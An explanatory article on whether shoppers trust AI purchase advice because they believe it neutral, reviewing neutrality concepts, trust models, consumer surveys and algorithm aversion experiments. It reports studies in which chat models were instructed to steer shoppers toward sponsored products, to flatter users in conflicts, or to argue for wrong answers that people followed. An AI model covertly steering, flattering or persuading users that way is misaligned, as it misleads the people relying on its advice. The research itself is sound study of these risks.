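# Belief in algorithmic neutrality and trust in AI purchase advice

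## What does it mean to think that an AI adviser is neutral?

Algorithmic neutrality is the idea that a computer system produces its results without taking sides. People have long argued over whether search engines and news feeds are neutral, and they now argue the same about AI systems that help people decide what to buy. AI purchase advice is a product recommendation from one of these systems, such as a row of suggestions on a retailer's website or an answer from a chat assistant like ChatGPT or a shop's own chatbot. The neutrality belief is the lay belief that the system has no interest of its own in what it recommends and takes no side. One popular explanation of why people trust AI purchase advice is that they think a machine has nothing to gain from the sale.

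Whether the explanation is right depends on what people mean by "neutral" and "trust", and each word covers several things that don't always occur together. Suppose a shopper has about $150 to spend on headphones for a noisy train. An advertisement on a video site shows her a pair. A reviewer ranks the same pair first on his website, where he earns an affiliate commission from the retailer whenever a reader follows his link and buys. An assistant in an electronics shop recommends it. Then she types her budget and her commute into a chatbot, and it names that pair too. The headphones and the price are the same each time, so if she trusts one recommendation more than another, the reason is probably what she thinks of the source.

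### Four meanings of "neutral"

A shopper who thinks that a chatbot is neutral may mean that it is disinterested, with no commission to earn or sales target to meet. She may mean that it is impartial and does not favour one brand over another. She may mean that it is accurate, and that the headphones it recommends really are the best for her money. Or she may mean that it is independent, and that nobody who runs it or pays for it has shaped what it recommends.

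An adviser can have one of these qualities without the others. The reviewer has an interest in the sale but may still be accurate, since the commission doesn't affect how good the headphones are. The shop assistant may earn a flat salary, and so gain nothing from which pair the customer buys, but still push the brand he wears himself. A poster for the headphones gains nothing from a sale either, but people know the manufacturer paid for it, so they don't call it neutral.

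Phillips-Brown (2023) argues in *Algorithmic neutrality* that a system is neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in how it reaches its results. A tour guide whose job is to show visitors the local sights is not neutral if he keeps taking them to shops that pay him a kickback. A photocopier that will not copy banknotes is not neutral either, even though it has no interests, because its manufacturer built in a concern for the currency that has nothing to do with making copies. Software can also make money for its owner without having interests of its own. In Phillips-Brown's main example, the European Union fined Google €2.42 billion after finding that its search engine unfairly favoured Google's own shopping service over competitors.

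A chatbot can be in the same position. The company that runs it can instruct it to promote certain headphones, or can sell advertising around its answers, as some companies now do. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers instructed a chat model to steer shoppers towards products treated as sponsored for the study. The model had no stake in any sale, but its advice was not independent. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies the psychology of media at Penn State, made the same distinction in the university's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. Machines might have no ulterior motives, he said, but the people who develop and run them could still exploit the trust people place in them as a result.

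Phillips-Brown goes further and argues that complete neutrality is impossible for search engines and most other influential algorithms. A search engine aims at relevance, but relevance has several dimensions and there is no correct way to weigh them. When one page does better on one dimension and worse on another, something besides relevance has to determine which ranks higher. Recommending headphones raises the same problem, because one pair may block more noise while another is lighter and runs longer between charges. The shopper's mention of the train settles part of the weighting, but a request for just "good headphones" would settle none of it. Choosing at random would not be neutral either, since a draw among all suitable models favours a manufacturer that makes twenty of them, while a draw among manufacturers favours one that makes a single model.

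Outside values can therefore enter in two ways, which Phillips-Brown calls overriding and supplementing. If a payment moves a worse product above a better one, it overrides suitability. If neither product is better overall and the payment decides which comes first, it only supplements suitability. Supplementing is much harder to catch because each recommendation is defensible on its own and would pass an accuracy test, even though the seller's payment decided the ranking.

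An adviser can achieve a narrower kind of neutrality, which Phillips-Brown calls local neutrality and which means keeping out values of one particular kind, such as the operator's financial interests. This comes close to what a shopper needs from independence, but it does not guarantee impartiality. A system that gives heavy weight to how well known a product is puts small manufacturers at a disadvantage, even if nobody has paid to influence it. Partiality is also not always unfair. Phillips-Brown imagines a market split among forty small search engines, some of which favour their owners' products and tell their users so, and suggests that this might be quite fair. Similarly, a shop that sells only its own brand of headphones, under its own name, is not cheating its customers.

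### Three kinds of AI purchase advice

How much independence a shopper should expect from an AI adviser depends on the type of system. A recommender system selects suggestions from a large body of data, based on a customer's recorded preferences, interests and earlier behaviour. *In Thy Recommendation We Trust* (Wang, Busljeta Banks and van Berlo, 2024) uses roughly this definition. A familiar example is the row of headphones under "recommended for you" on the page of a retailer, which profits from sales.

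In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) distinguishes a general-purpose AI assistant, which should help a buyer compare options and leave her free to buy nothing, from a merchant's sales agent, which should also move a suitable buyer towards a purchase. He points out that a careful comparison of two laptops can be excellent advice and still fail by every standard of salesmanship. Tannenbaum works for a company that monitors how brands appear in AI answers, so he has a commercial stake in the subject, but the distinction does not depend on his data. The same model can also fill both roles, as it did in a small pilot where he changed only its instructions.

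A seller's chatbot plays the same role as a shop assistant, so a shopper who expects it to be independent is mistaken. She has more reason to expect independence from a general chat assistant, but less information with which to check whether it is independent.

### Trust, and acting on advice

Most psychological research on trust in AI borrows a model of trust between people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor them. This willingness depends partly on a person's general readiness to trust and partly on how she sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the matter at hand, benevolence is wanting to do the truster good "aside from an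 egocentric profit motive", and integrity is holding to principles that the truster accepts. In the version that Wang and her co-authors use for recommender systems, ability means that the suggestions fit the customer's needs, benevolence that the system acts in her best interest, and integrity that it keeps its commitments and is credible.

The neutrality belief fits poorly under benevolence, although it seems to belong there. Mayer and colleagues' main example of benevolence is a mentor who helps a protégé out of attachment, without any reward. A disinterested chatbot has no reason to mislead the shopper, but it has no attachment to her either. The belief is closer to a finding they cite from persuasion studies at Yale in the 1950s, that listeners trust a speaker less if he has something to gain by lying. Believing that the chatbot is disinterested removes one reason for distrust, but a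 positive reason for trust has to come from something else, and the obvious candidate is ability. The shopper may think that the chatbot has absorbed every headphone review on the web, and never think about commissions. Trust in the chatbot's ability is the main rival to the popular explanation, and researchers cannot tell the two apart with a questionnaire whose only question is "how much do you trust it?"

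Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, draw a similar distinction between performance trust (does the system work?) and moral trust (is it honest and well-intentioned?). They cite a preprint on 20 AI systems in which the balance between the two varied by system. Performance mattered more for Google Maps, and morality mattered more for autonomous killer drones. They also report that some philosophers consider the idea of trusting a machine confused, because trust requires goodwill and machines have none. On that view, a shopper can only rely on a chatbot, as she relies on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people do treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not they should. That reply seems sufficient for a study of lay beliefs.

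Stated trust is how much people say they trust a source, such as the six out of seven the shopper gives the chatbot on a questionnaire. Reliance is how far they act on its advice, as when she buys the headphones it named. Everett and colleagues describe mismatches in both directions. Some people report trust in an AI system but never use it. In a cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. Mayer and colleagues observe that people readily go along with someone they do not trust when they have little to lose. For example, if a shop accepts returns free of charge, the shopper can follow advice she only half believes.

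### Why a machine might seem neutral

The first of two theories is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that something done by a machine is objective, accurate and secure. *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* (Waddell, 2025) traces the idea to research on news. In 2001 Sundar and Nass found that people rated news stories higher in quality when they believed a computer, rather than a human editor, had selected them, though ratings of credibility and liking did not differ. In 2008 Sundar proposed the heuristic as the mechanism, suggesting that if a machine chose the story, people conclude that "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". He was referring to editors' political bias, whereas shoppers worry about financial bias, so applying the heuristic to advice about headphones requires separate evidence.

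Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, ran an experiment on travel booking, which is closer to shopping. They had 160 people look for a plane ticket with the help of a machine or human chat agent, which then asked for their credit card details. People were more willing to give the details to the machine. This preference was much stronger among people who already believed that machines are superior, and Penn State reports that the kind of agent made no difference to people without that belief. Participants reported what they intended to do, which is a form of stated trust.

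The heuristic is also broader than the neutrality belief. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which used three surveys of 1,129 people in total to build a seven-item scale for it, lists labels that people attach to machines, including "expert", "efficient", "fair", "rigid" and "superfluous". Only "fair" comes close to neutrality, so someone who scores high on the scale may admire what machines can do without thinking them neutral. Other people apply a negative version of the heuristic, and which version a person applies may depend on what she thinks of people. In research on content moderation, *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) found that users who distrust other humans tend to be more positive towards machines. If that carries over to shopping, the neutrality belief may come partly from bad experiences with salespeople.

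People also don't take this shortcut every time a machine is present. Waddell told some of 820 people that a human had written a news story and the rest that an AI had, and found no significant difference on nine of eleven measures. People rated the human author higher on the other two, authenticity and trustworthiness. Under the theory, the shortcut may also be less likely with chat assistants, because a machine that converses like a person gives a weaker cue that it is a machine.

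The second theory, from Friestad and Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), proposes that people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and draw on this knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. A shopper knows that an advertisement is meant to sell her something, and she knows or can guess that a shop assistant may be on commission, so she discounts their claims or at least examines them more closely.

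People use what they know about persuasion only when something brings it to mind. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) argued that this happens when people infer that a salesperson may be acting from a motive to persuade. When an ulterior motive was obvious, both busy customers and unoccupied onlookers used persuasion knowledge. When it was less obvious, busy customers were less likely to use it, and they judged the salesperson more sincere than the onlookers did. A shopper asking an AI adviser for a recommendation is also busy, comparing battery lives and prices, and the chat window has no price tag, name badge or sales counter to suggest a motive. Their model therefore predicts that she will take the recommendation at face value.

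That prediction does not require shoppers to believe that the chatbot is neutral. A shopper who has never wondered whether anyone profits from the chatbot's answer behaves much like one who has wondered and decided that nobody does. But if a researcher asks the first shopper, "Do you think this chatbot has an interest in what you buy?", the question may make her consider the motive for the first time. Her answer will then describe a suspicion or a confidence that she did not have while she was shopping.

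An experiment on policy issues, not shopping, supports the idea that an adviser's motive matters more than whether it is a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that when researchers disclosed a chatbot's intent to persuade, the average shift in people's attitudes fell from about 13 points to 6.3, and people became more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. An otherwise identical notice that left out the intent to persuade made no difference.

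Researchers often use mediation analysis to find out whether a belief, such as belief in an adviser's neutrality, produces trust. This statistical method estimates how much of one variable's effect on another runs through a third variable that the researchers have measured. If shoppers trust a chatbot more than a shop assistant, for instance, it estimates how much of the gap is accounted for by their answers to a question about hidden motives. Waddell complains that most studies of automated news cite the machine heuristic as the reason for a difference without measuring it.

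### The claim as a chain

The popular explanation is a chain of four claims, and any of them can fail while others hold.

1. People hold the neutrality belief. The shopper may instead assume that somebody pays for the chatbot's answers, or have no opinion until a researcher asks for one.
2. People trust AI purchase advice more than they trust other sources. She may rank the chatbot above the advertisement and below the reviewer, and the order may change again when she spends her $150.
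3. The belief causes the trust. She may hold the belief and yet trust the chatbot for its knowledge of headphones, in which case news of a commission should trouble her less.
4. The belief is true. Any machine is disinterested, so for purchase advice the claim turns on independence. If this link alone breaks, the shopper has dropped her guard for a reason that does not exist, and whoever pays for the chatbot's answers gets the benefit.

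## How many people think that AI is neutral?

The share of people who think AI is neutral ranges from a tenth to a little over half across surveys, and much of the difference comes from the question asked. When pollsters ask Americans in general terms whether AI is unbiased, three or four in ten say yes. When pollsters bring up advertisers, the share drops to about a fifth or less. The popular explanation depends on whether people think an AI adviser has anything to gain from a sale, but none of the surveys asked exactly that. They asked about bias, fairness or the influence of advertisers, and a shopper can answer these questions without having thought about commissions.

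### Questions about bias in general

For its August 2026 report *Who's buying?*, the marketing company RTB House surveyed 1,840 people in the United States, Britain, France and Japan. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), 42% of the Americans and 37% of people in the other three countries agreed, somewhat or strongly, that AI gives "trusted, unbiased information". The statement combines trust with lack of bias, so someone who trusts chatbots because they are usually right may agree without having any view on whether chatbots take sides.

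RTB House sells retargeting, ads shown to people who have already visited a shop's website, so it benefits when shoppers take longer to decide. That interest matters more for the report's main finding, that AI lengthens the search, than for the neutrality figure. But the reporting is careless in places. PPC Land noticed that the labels on two panels of one chart seem to be swapped, and RTB House published no separate sample sizes for Britain, France and Japan.

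Two general polls on AI give lower figures. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026 how much they trust AI to "make unbiased decisions". Eight percent trusted it a great deal and 24% a fair amount, while 56% answered "not much" or "not at all". *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a survey on AI's ability to make fair and unbiased decisions, which Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. Two percent of American adults trusted AI fully to do this, 29% trusted it somewhat and 60% distrusted it. According to Candid, the sample was 3,128 adults, who answered online in April and May 2025.

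Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Its *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that trust in AI is still low and largely unchanged, although the share of adults who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% to 68% in a year. The share of Americans who trust AI to be unbiased in general therefore seems fairly stable at about a third.

These people may not have been thinking of purchases. "Decisions" suggests job applications, loans and court cases, and "bias" suggests prejudice against a group of people. Someone who suspects a hiring program of marking women down may not have the same worry about a chatbot that recommends headphones. Someone else may consider a machine free of prejudice and still assume that its owner takes money from brands. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked a question closer to whose interests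 AI serves. Only 28.9% of Americans said that generative AI, the kind that writes answers and makes images, can operate in the public's best interest.

YouGov's poll also found that more people trusted AI to provide accurate information (47%) than to be unbiased (32%). People with a college degree were more likely than people without one to trust its accuracy (57% against 42%), but about equally likely to trust it to be unbiased (33% and 32%). If people make the same distinction when shopping, many who take a chatbot's advice will be relying on its knowledge rather than its neutrality.

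### Questions about advertisers

SearchTides (2026), an agency that helps brands get recommended by AI systems, asked 1,001 American adults in March 2026 whether Google's AI favours advertisers and big brands. Only 10% chose the answer "no, they're neutral". The agency's press release gives the share who believe in the bias as seven in ten in its first line and nine in ten further down, perhaps because only the second figure includes the weaker versions of "yes". Respondents had a recent reason for suspicion, since Google had introduced shopping ads in its AI Mode search the month before.

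For *AI Powered Shopping* (2026), the marketing agency PartnerCentric surveyed 1,004 consumers on 16 and 17 December 2025. Of these, 78% believed that advertisers already influenced the shopping recommendations of AI chatbots. The agency considered this untrue at the time. If it was right, most respondents assumed a commercial interest before one existed. One plausible reason, suggested by Gary Sankary, a commentator on the retail trade site RetailWire, is that people see AI as an extension of the technology that has served them ads for years.

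In the same survey, 47% said they trust chatbots to give them the best answers. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter of the sample believed that advertisers influence the advice and trusted it anyway. Their trust cannot come from a belief that chatbots are neutral.

RetailWire's *Will Shoppers Ever Stop Second-Guessing AI Brand Recommendations?* (April 2026) reported a survey by Idea Grove, a public relations agency, that sorted shoppers into four groups. One group, 27% of shoppers, suspected that some brands had "gamed" the algorithm. The largest group, at 40%, found AI useful but remained sceptical, 19% did not trust AI recommendations at all, and 15% believed that AI recommends the best options. Each shopper belongs to only one group, so the 27% does not include everyone who suspects gaming. Some of the 19% who do not trust AI recommendations surely suspect it too.

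Suspecting that brands game AI results is also different from the suspicion that PartnerCentric measured. A headphone maker can hire an agency to fill the web with flattering material that a chatbot then picks up. The company that runs the chatbot earns nothing from this, but the headphone maker has still influenced the chatbot's advice. About 48% of Idea Grove's respondents did not know that brands often pay agencies to influence AI results, and among older Americans the share was 65%. These figures may be too low, because people who learn a fact from a survey question sometimes claim to have known it already.

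All three agencies sell publicity or visibility to brands, and a striking headline attracts clients whatever the finding. Their samples may also differ from the public. Only 7% of PartnerCentric's respondents said they never use AI, compared with 26% of YouGov's. But the three agencies' results agree in direction, and they differ so much from RTB House's that sampling alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

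### Why the answers change with the wording

Some pollsters ask people to compare AI with humans, and these questions produce the answers most favourable to AI. The polling company Ipsos (2024) found that in 29 of 32 countries, more people thought humans were likely to discriminate against others than thought the same of AI. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (Ipsos, 2025) reported that 54% of people worldwide trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, while 45% trusted other people not to. The table lists the main questions from the most favourable answer to the least.

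| Survey | What people answered | Share giving the more "neutral" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2025, worldwide | Whether they trust AI not to discriminate or show bias | 54% |
| PPC Land on RTB House, June–July 2026, US | Whether AI gives trusted, unbiased information | 42% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026, US | How much they trust AI to make unbiased decisions | 32% |
| Vigers and Lall, April–May 2025, US | How much they trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions | 31% |
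| PartnerCentric, December 2025 | Whether advertisers already influence AI shopping advice | 22% at most |
| SearchTides, March 2026, US | Whether Google's AI favours advertisers and big brands | 10% |

In its review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, the Centre for the Governance of AI warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they sample and when. The surveys in the table differ in country, date and sample, so wording cannot explain every gap between their results. But it probably explains a good part of the differences, in several ways.

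Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given, a habit that researchers call acquiescence. An RTB House respondent with no firm view might "somewhat agree" that AI is unbiased, but might just as readily have agreed that advertisers influence it. The 42% and 78% figures may therefore both be too high, even though they suggest opposite views of AI.

The choice of answers matters too, because SearchTides offered one neutral answer and several versions of "yes", and some undecided people will have picked a mild "yes" as the safe choice. Its question also named a possible source of bias, the kind of cue that brought out persuasion knowledge in Campbell and Kirmani's study of salespeople. The 10% are people who still called Google's AI neutral after being reminded who might be paying. The woman shopping for headphones gets no such reminder, so the 10% and the other 90% may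 be poor estimates of how many shoppers are unsuspecting and how many are wary.

A more basic reason is that the two beliefs don't contradict each other. A person may think that the machine itself is unbiased but the companies around it are not, which is the distinction Sundar drew between machines and the people who run them. Such a person can truthfully agree both that AI is unbiased and that advertisers influence it, and her belief that the machine is neutral gives her no reason to be less wary. Pollsters would have to ask the same people both questions to find out how many think this way.

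The answer changes again when surveys ask people to compare AI with something else. PartnerCentric asked consumers to rank the least biased sources on the internet, and 24% put AI recommendations first, behind Reddit (41%) and review sites (29%). However, someone who thinks every source is biased still has to put one first. The Ipsos figures likewise reflect people's opinion of each other as much as their opinion of AI.

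The same pattern turned up before chatbots existed. In the Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Use 2012*, 66% of American search engine users called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information. In its *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* of 2018, only 40% of Americans thought computer programs could make decisions without human bias, and 58% thought programs would always reflect the biases of the people who design them. These figures don't measure a trend, because the first question was about a service that people used every day and found useful, while the second was about what is possible in principle. Opinion may still have become less favorable in those six years.

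### Who holds the belief

Younger adults are more likely than older ones to think that AI is neutral. In the YouGov poll, 39% of people under 30 trusted AI to make unbiased decisions, as did 37% of those aged 30 to 44, 31% of those aged 45 to 64 and 22% of those over 65. Each age group had between 200 and 315 respondents, so the gap between the two youngest groups is too small to be meaningful, but the drop in the oldest group is too large to be due to chance. Older people also distinguish more sharply between neutrality and accuracy. Among the over-65s, 46% trusted AI to be accurate, more than twice as many as trusted it to be unbiased.

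The evidence on the youngest adults is less clear. In RTB House's survey, American Millennials, now roughly 30 to 45 years old, were the most likely to agree that AI is trusted and unbiased, at 48%. Idea Grove found that trust in AI recommendations was highest in the next generation, Generation Z, at 43%, compared with 18% among baby boomers. But 58% of PartnerCentric's Generation Z respondents said that they do not trust chatbots to give them the best answers. The Idea Grove and PartnerCentric figures measure trust, which people may have for reasons other than believing that AI is neutral. Results for a single generation can also easily be wrong in a small commercial survey.

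Vigers and Lall found that 46% of AI users trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. Users made up 39% of the sample, according to Candid, which implies that only about one in five non-users trust it to do so. AI use rose between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 surveys while trust hardly moved, which is easier to explain if people who already trust AI take it up first than if using AI makes people think it is fair.

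General enthusiasm for AI also affects the answers. In the 2025 survey, 56% of those who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible trusted it, against 30% of those who put safety rules first. Some people who tell pollsters that AI is unbiased may be expressing a liking for the technology. Political party makes little difference to belief that AI's decisions are unbiased, which YouGov found among 35% of Democrats, 37% of Republicans and 28% of independents.

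There is little evidence on how countries differ. RTB House found somewhat more agreement in the United States than in its other three markets, but it combined those three, and Britain and Japan may differ more from each other than either does from the United States. The Ipsos comparisons cover many more countries but concern discrimination, not buying. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) did include a hypothetical question about advertisers, and 46% of people across 32 countries said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers.

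### What people say without a question about bias

Researchers can get around the problem of wording by letting people describe machines in their own words. To develop the scale in *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar asked 270 people open-ended questions, then wrote questionnaire items based on the replies and their own definition of the shortcut. They gave these items to 448 other people and used exploratory factor analysis to group items that people answered similarly. A further survey of 411 people confirmed the grouping.

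Besides the seven items, the study found six sets of labels for machines, and "fair" is only one of them. The six are formative indicators, which means they contribute to the shortcut rather than result from it. They need not occur together, just as income and schooling both contribute to social standing but many people have one without the other. A high score therefore doesn't prove a belief in neutrality. The scale also can't show how many people hold that belief, because it compares people with one another and sets no threshold above which someone "believes".

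People seem to explain their trust in AI answers mostly in terms of ability. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), half of the people who had come across AI answers in search said that they trust them. They stressed speed, convenience and the vast amount of information that AI brings together. The survey was about news and search, and people may give the reasons that come to mind most easily, but it offers little support for the idea that people think first of a machine's lack of motives.

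A small minority of people bring up AI's neutrality unprompted. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on flattery in AI advice about personal conflicts. Participants considered either an imagined dispute or a real one from their own lives. Some got an AI that took their side, others an AI that found them in the wrong, and afterwards everyone wrote a few sentences about the AI. The researchers then used a language model to pick out the comments that called it objective, fair or unbiased.

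Comments calling the AI objective appeared in 7% of the reflections on the flattering AI and 8% of those on the critical one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants praised the flattering AI for guidance "free from bias". Cheng and colleagues note that the true shares must be higher, because their count misses people who thought the AI was objective but did not write it down. The advice was also about quarrels, not purchases, and nobody stood to earn a commission from it.

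In the experiment with real disputes, people were about as likely to call the flattering AI objective as the critical one, and this similarity is more informative than the size of either share. The researchers had instructed the flattering AI to treat the participant's conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the critical AI to treat it as the opposite, so each AI's verdict was fixed before the conversation began.

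## Do people follow algorithms more readily than human advisers?

People often follow an algorithm more readily than another person, but they tend to drop it after seeing it make mistakes, and they trust it less with tasks that seem to call for human feeling. Algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person, and algorithm aversion means giving it less weight than equally good human advice. The classic experiments on both tested forecasts and guesses, not purchases, so they are only indirect evidence on whether shoppers trust AI purchase advice more than other sources. They are even weaker evidence on whether a belief that algorithms are neutral produces that trust, because in most of them the adviser had nothing to gain.

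### Dropping an algorithm after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to act as admissions officers and predict how successful past business school students had been compared with their classmates. The participants used real data, such as test scores and interview ratings, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, a dollar for each of ten predictions within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

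The researchers varied what people saw before they chose whether to bet on the model. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the true result after each. Another group saw the model's predictions and the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it, even though those predictions correlated more strongly with the students' actual success (0.53) than human predictions did (0.16). Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model outperform the human predictions, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

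Human mistakes, though usually larger, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on a human. The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which humans made almost twice as much error as the model. It also happened when people chose between the model and a stranger, so preferring one's own judgement cannot fully explain it.

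Dietvorst and colleagues used mediation analysis to look for the cause. Seeing the model perform lowered people's confidence in its predictions, which accounted for part of the effect, while their confidence in the human predictions did not. People had also expected too much of the model from the start. In one study, control participants expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Even participants who had seen it perform expected about 15.

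### Giving more weight to an algorithm

Later writers often cited these results as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, pointed out that the 2015 studies concerned how people respond after seeing an algorithm err. Their own experiments tested how people respond before that, using identical advice and changing only its label.

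In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of participants in an earlier study and one pound below the man's actual weight. Half read that it was the average estimate of past participants, and the other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates.

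The researchers measured reliance with a standard quantity called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. Suppose she first guesses 183 pounds and the advice is 163. If she then lowers her guess to 174, her weight on advice is (174 − 183) ÷ (163 − 183), or 0.45. If she lowers it only to 177, the weight is 0.30. In the experiment, the average weight was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people.

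The gap was similar when participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the matchmaking experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

People still gave algorithms less weight than they should have. Someone who receives a guess from one randomly chosen person does best, on average, by moving their own estimate halfway towards it, and an average of many guesses should get more weight than that. Most people move only about a third of the way towards advice of any kind. Labelling advice as algorithmic therefore reduced people's general tendency to give advice too little weight, but did not make them follow it blindly.

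### When each reaction appears

Logg and colleagues reran the control condition of the airline study, in which nobody sees any predictions before choosing. They found that 88% of people bet on the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% bet on it over their own. Seeing an algorithm's errors and being able to back their own judgment therefore both make people look more averse to algorithms. Expertise seems to have a similar effect. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants when the advice was labelled as algorithmic.

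The human advisers in these experiments were ordinary people, and Logg and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer a human expert to an algorithm. This limits what we can conclude about purchases from their results. A shopper who wants headphones can consult a reviewer who has tested dozens of pairs, and she may prefer that reviewer's advice to an algorithm's even if she would choose the algorithm over a stranger's guess.

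*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants and concludes that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. In one experiment, the researchers placed advertisements for dating advice and financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating, 2.1% of people clicked on the human adviser's advertisement and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For finance, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%, too close to count as a difference. Clicking on an advertisement is a modest form of reliance, but it is a measure of behaviour rather than reported attitudes.

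How objective a task seems depends partly on its description. In Castelo and colleagues' *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), more people clicked on an advertisement for algorithmic dating when it claimed that quantifiable data are the best way to choose a partner. In another experiment, participants forecast a stock index with an algorithm's help. Those who read that feelings drive share prices relied on the algorithm only about half as much as those who read that numerical indicators do. The difference disappeared when participants had first read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions. Headphones are a mixed case because battery life is measurable but comfort is not.

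According to Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, Castelo and his co-authors have also suggested that Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation because their participants were judging on behalf of other people. This explanation rests on evidence that people feel more distant from decisions they make for someone else. It fits the matchmaking task well but fits the weight-guessing task poorly, since participants there were estimating a fact rather than deciding for anyone.

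The wording of the comparison can also change the result. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research in which different descriptions of the human and the algorithm changed how competent each seemed, and so whose advice people followed. People expect different things from "an algorithm" than from "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts", and from "another participant" than from "a doctor".

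### What the reviews add

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pooled the results of many of these experiments in a meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, and explained the conflicting findings with a Capability–Personalization Framework. Under this framework, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and that the decision does not need to be personalized. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

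MIT Sloan (2025), which employs one of the researchers behind the framework, notes that people readily choose AI over human experts to forecast stock trends but often prefer human decisions elsewhere, even when AI performs better. The framework accounts for this difference because a share price is the same for everybody, while a patient may want a doctor to treat her as an individual. For purchases, the framework suggests that a shopper could accept a chatbot's knowledge of headphones and still doubt that it can tell which pair would fit her.

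The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists other features of the studies that the authors tested for an effect on the results: whether the AI was a physical robot or only an algorithm, whether researchers measured behaviour or attitudes, and whether each participant saw both kinds of adviser or only one. The choice between behaviour and attitudes may well matter, since *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) cites a study in which people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasts did not predict whether they used the advice.

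*From Tools to Agents*, a larger meta-analysis, covers 287 effect sizes and more than 119,000 people. It too lists capability among the characteristics of AI that affect whether people accept it. *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) compares resistance to different types of AI across areas of use and over time. Schaap and Bosse count it among recent studies suggesting that people may have no default aversion to algorithms.

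Their own three experiments, with 841 participants, point the same way. People chose between human and algorithmic agents for financial and romantic decisions, and the researchers varied how good the outcome would be and how much control the person would keep. Both influenced the choice, but there was little sign that people rejected an agent just for being a machine. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divide about equally when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many moved towards it and many others did not change their preference. The direction of the preference depends on the task and on who the human is, so an average across all such studies would be a poor guide to any particular case.

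### Advisers that talk back

The algorithms in the older experiments produced a number, but a chat assistant can argue for its answer, respond to doubts and compliment the user. Two studies from 2026 compared chat assistants with human advisers in live conversation.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic. Each question had two possible answers, and students in a trial run got only 47% right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so that over the first four conversations it was right every time, half the time or never. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants still trusted it.

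When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the consistently wrong chatbot 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, and the researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants lost confidence in the model only after seeing the true results. A shopper rarely gets such evidence, because if her headphones work tolerably well, she never finds out that another pair would have suited her better.

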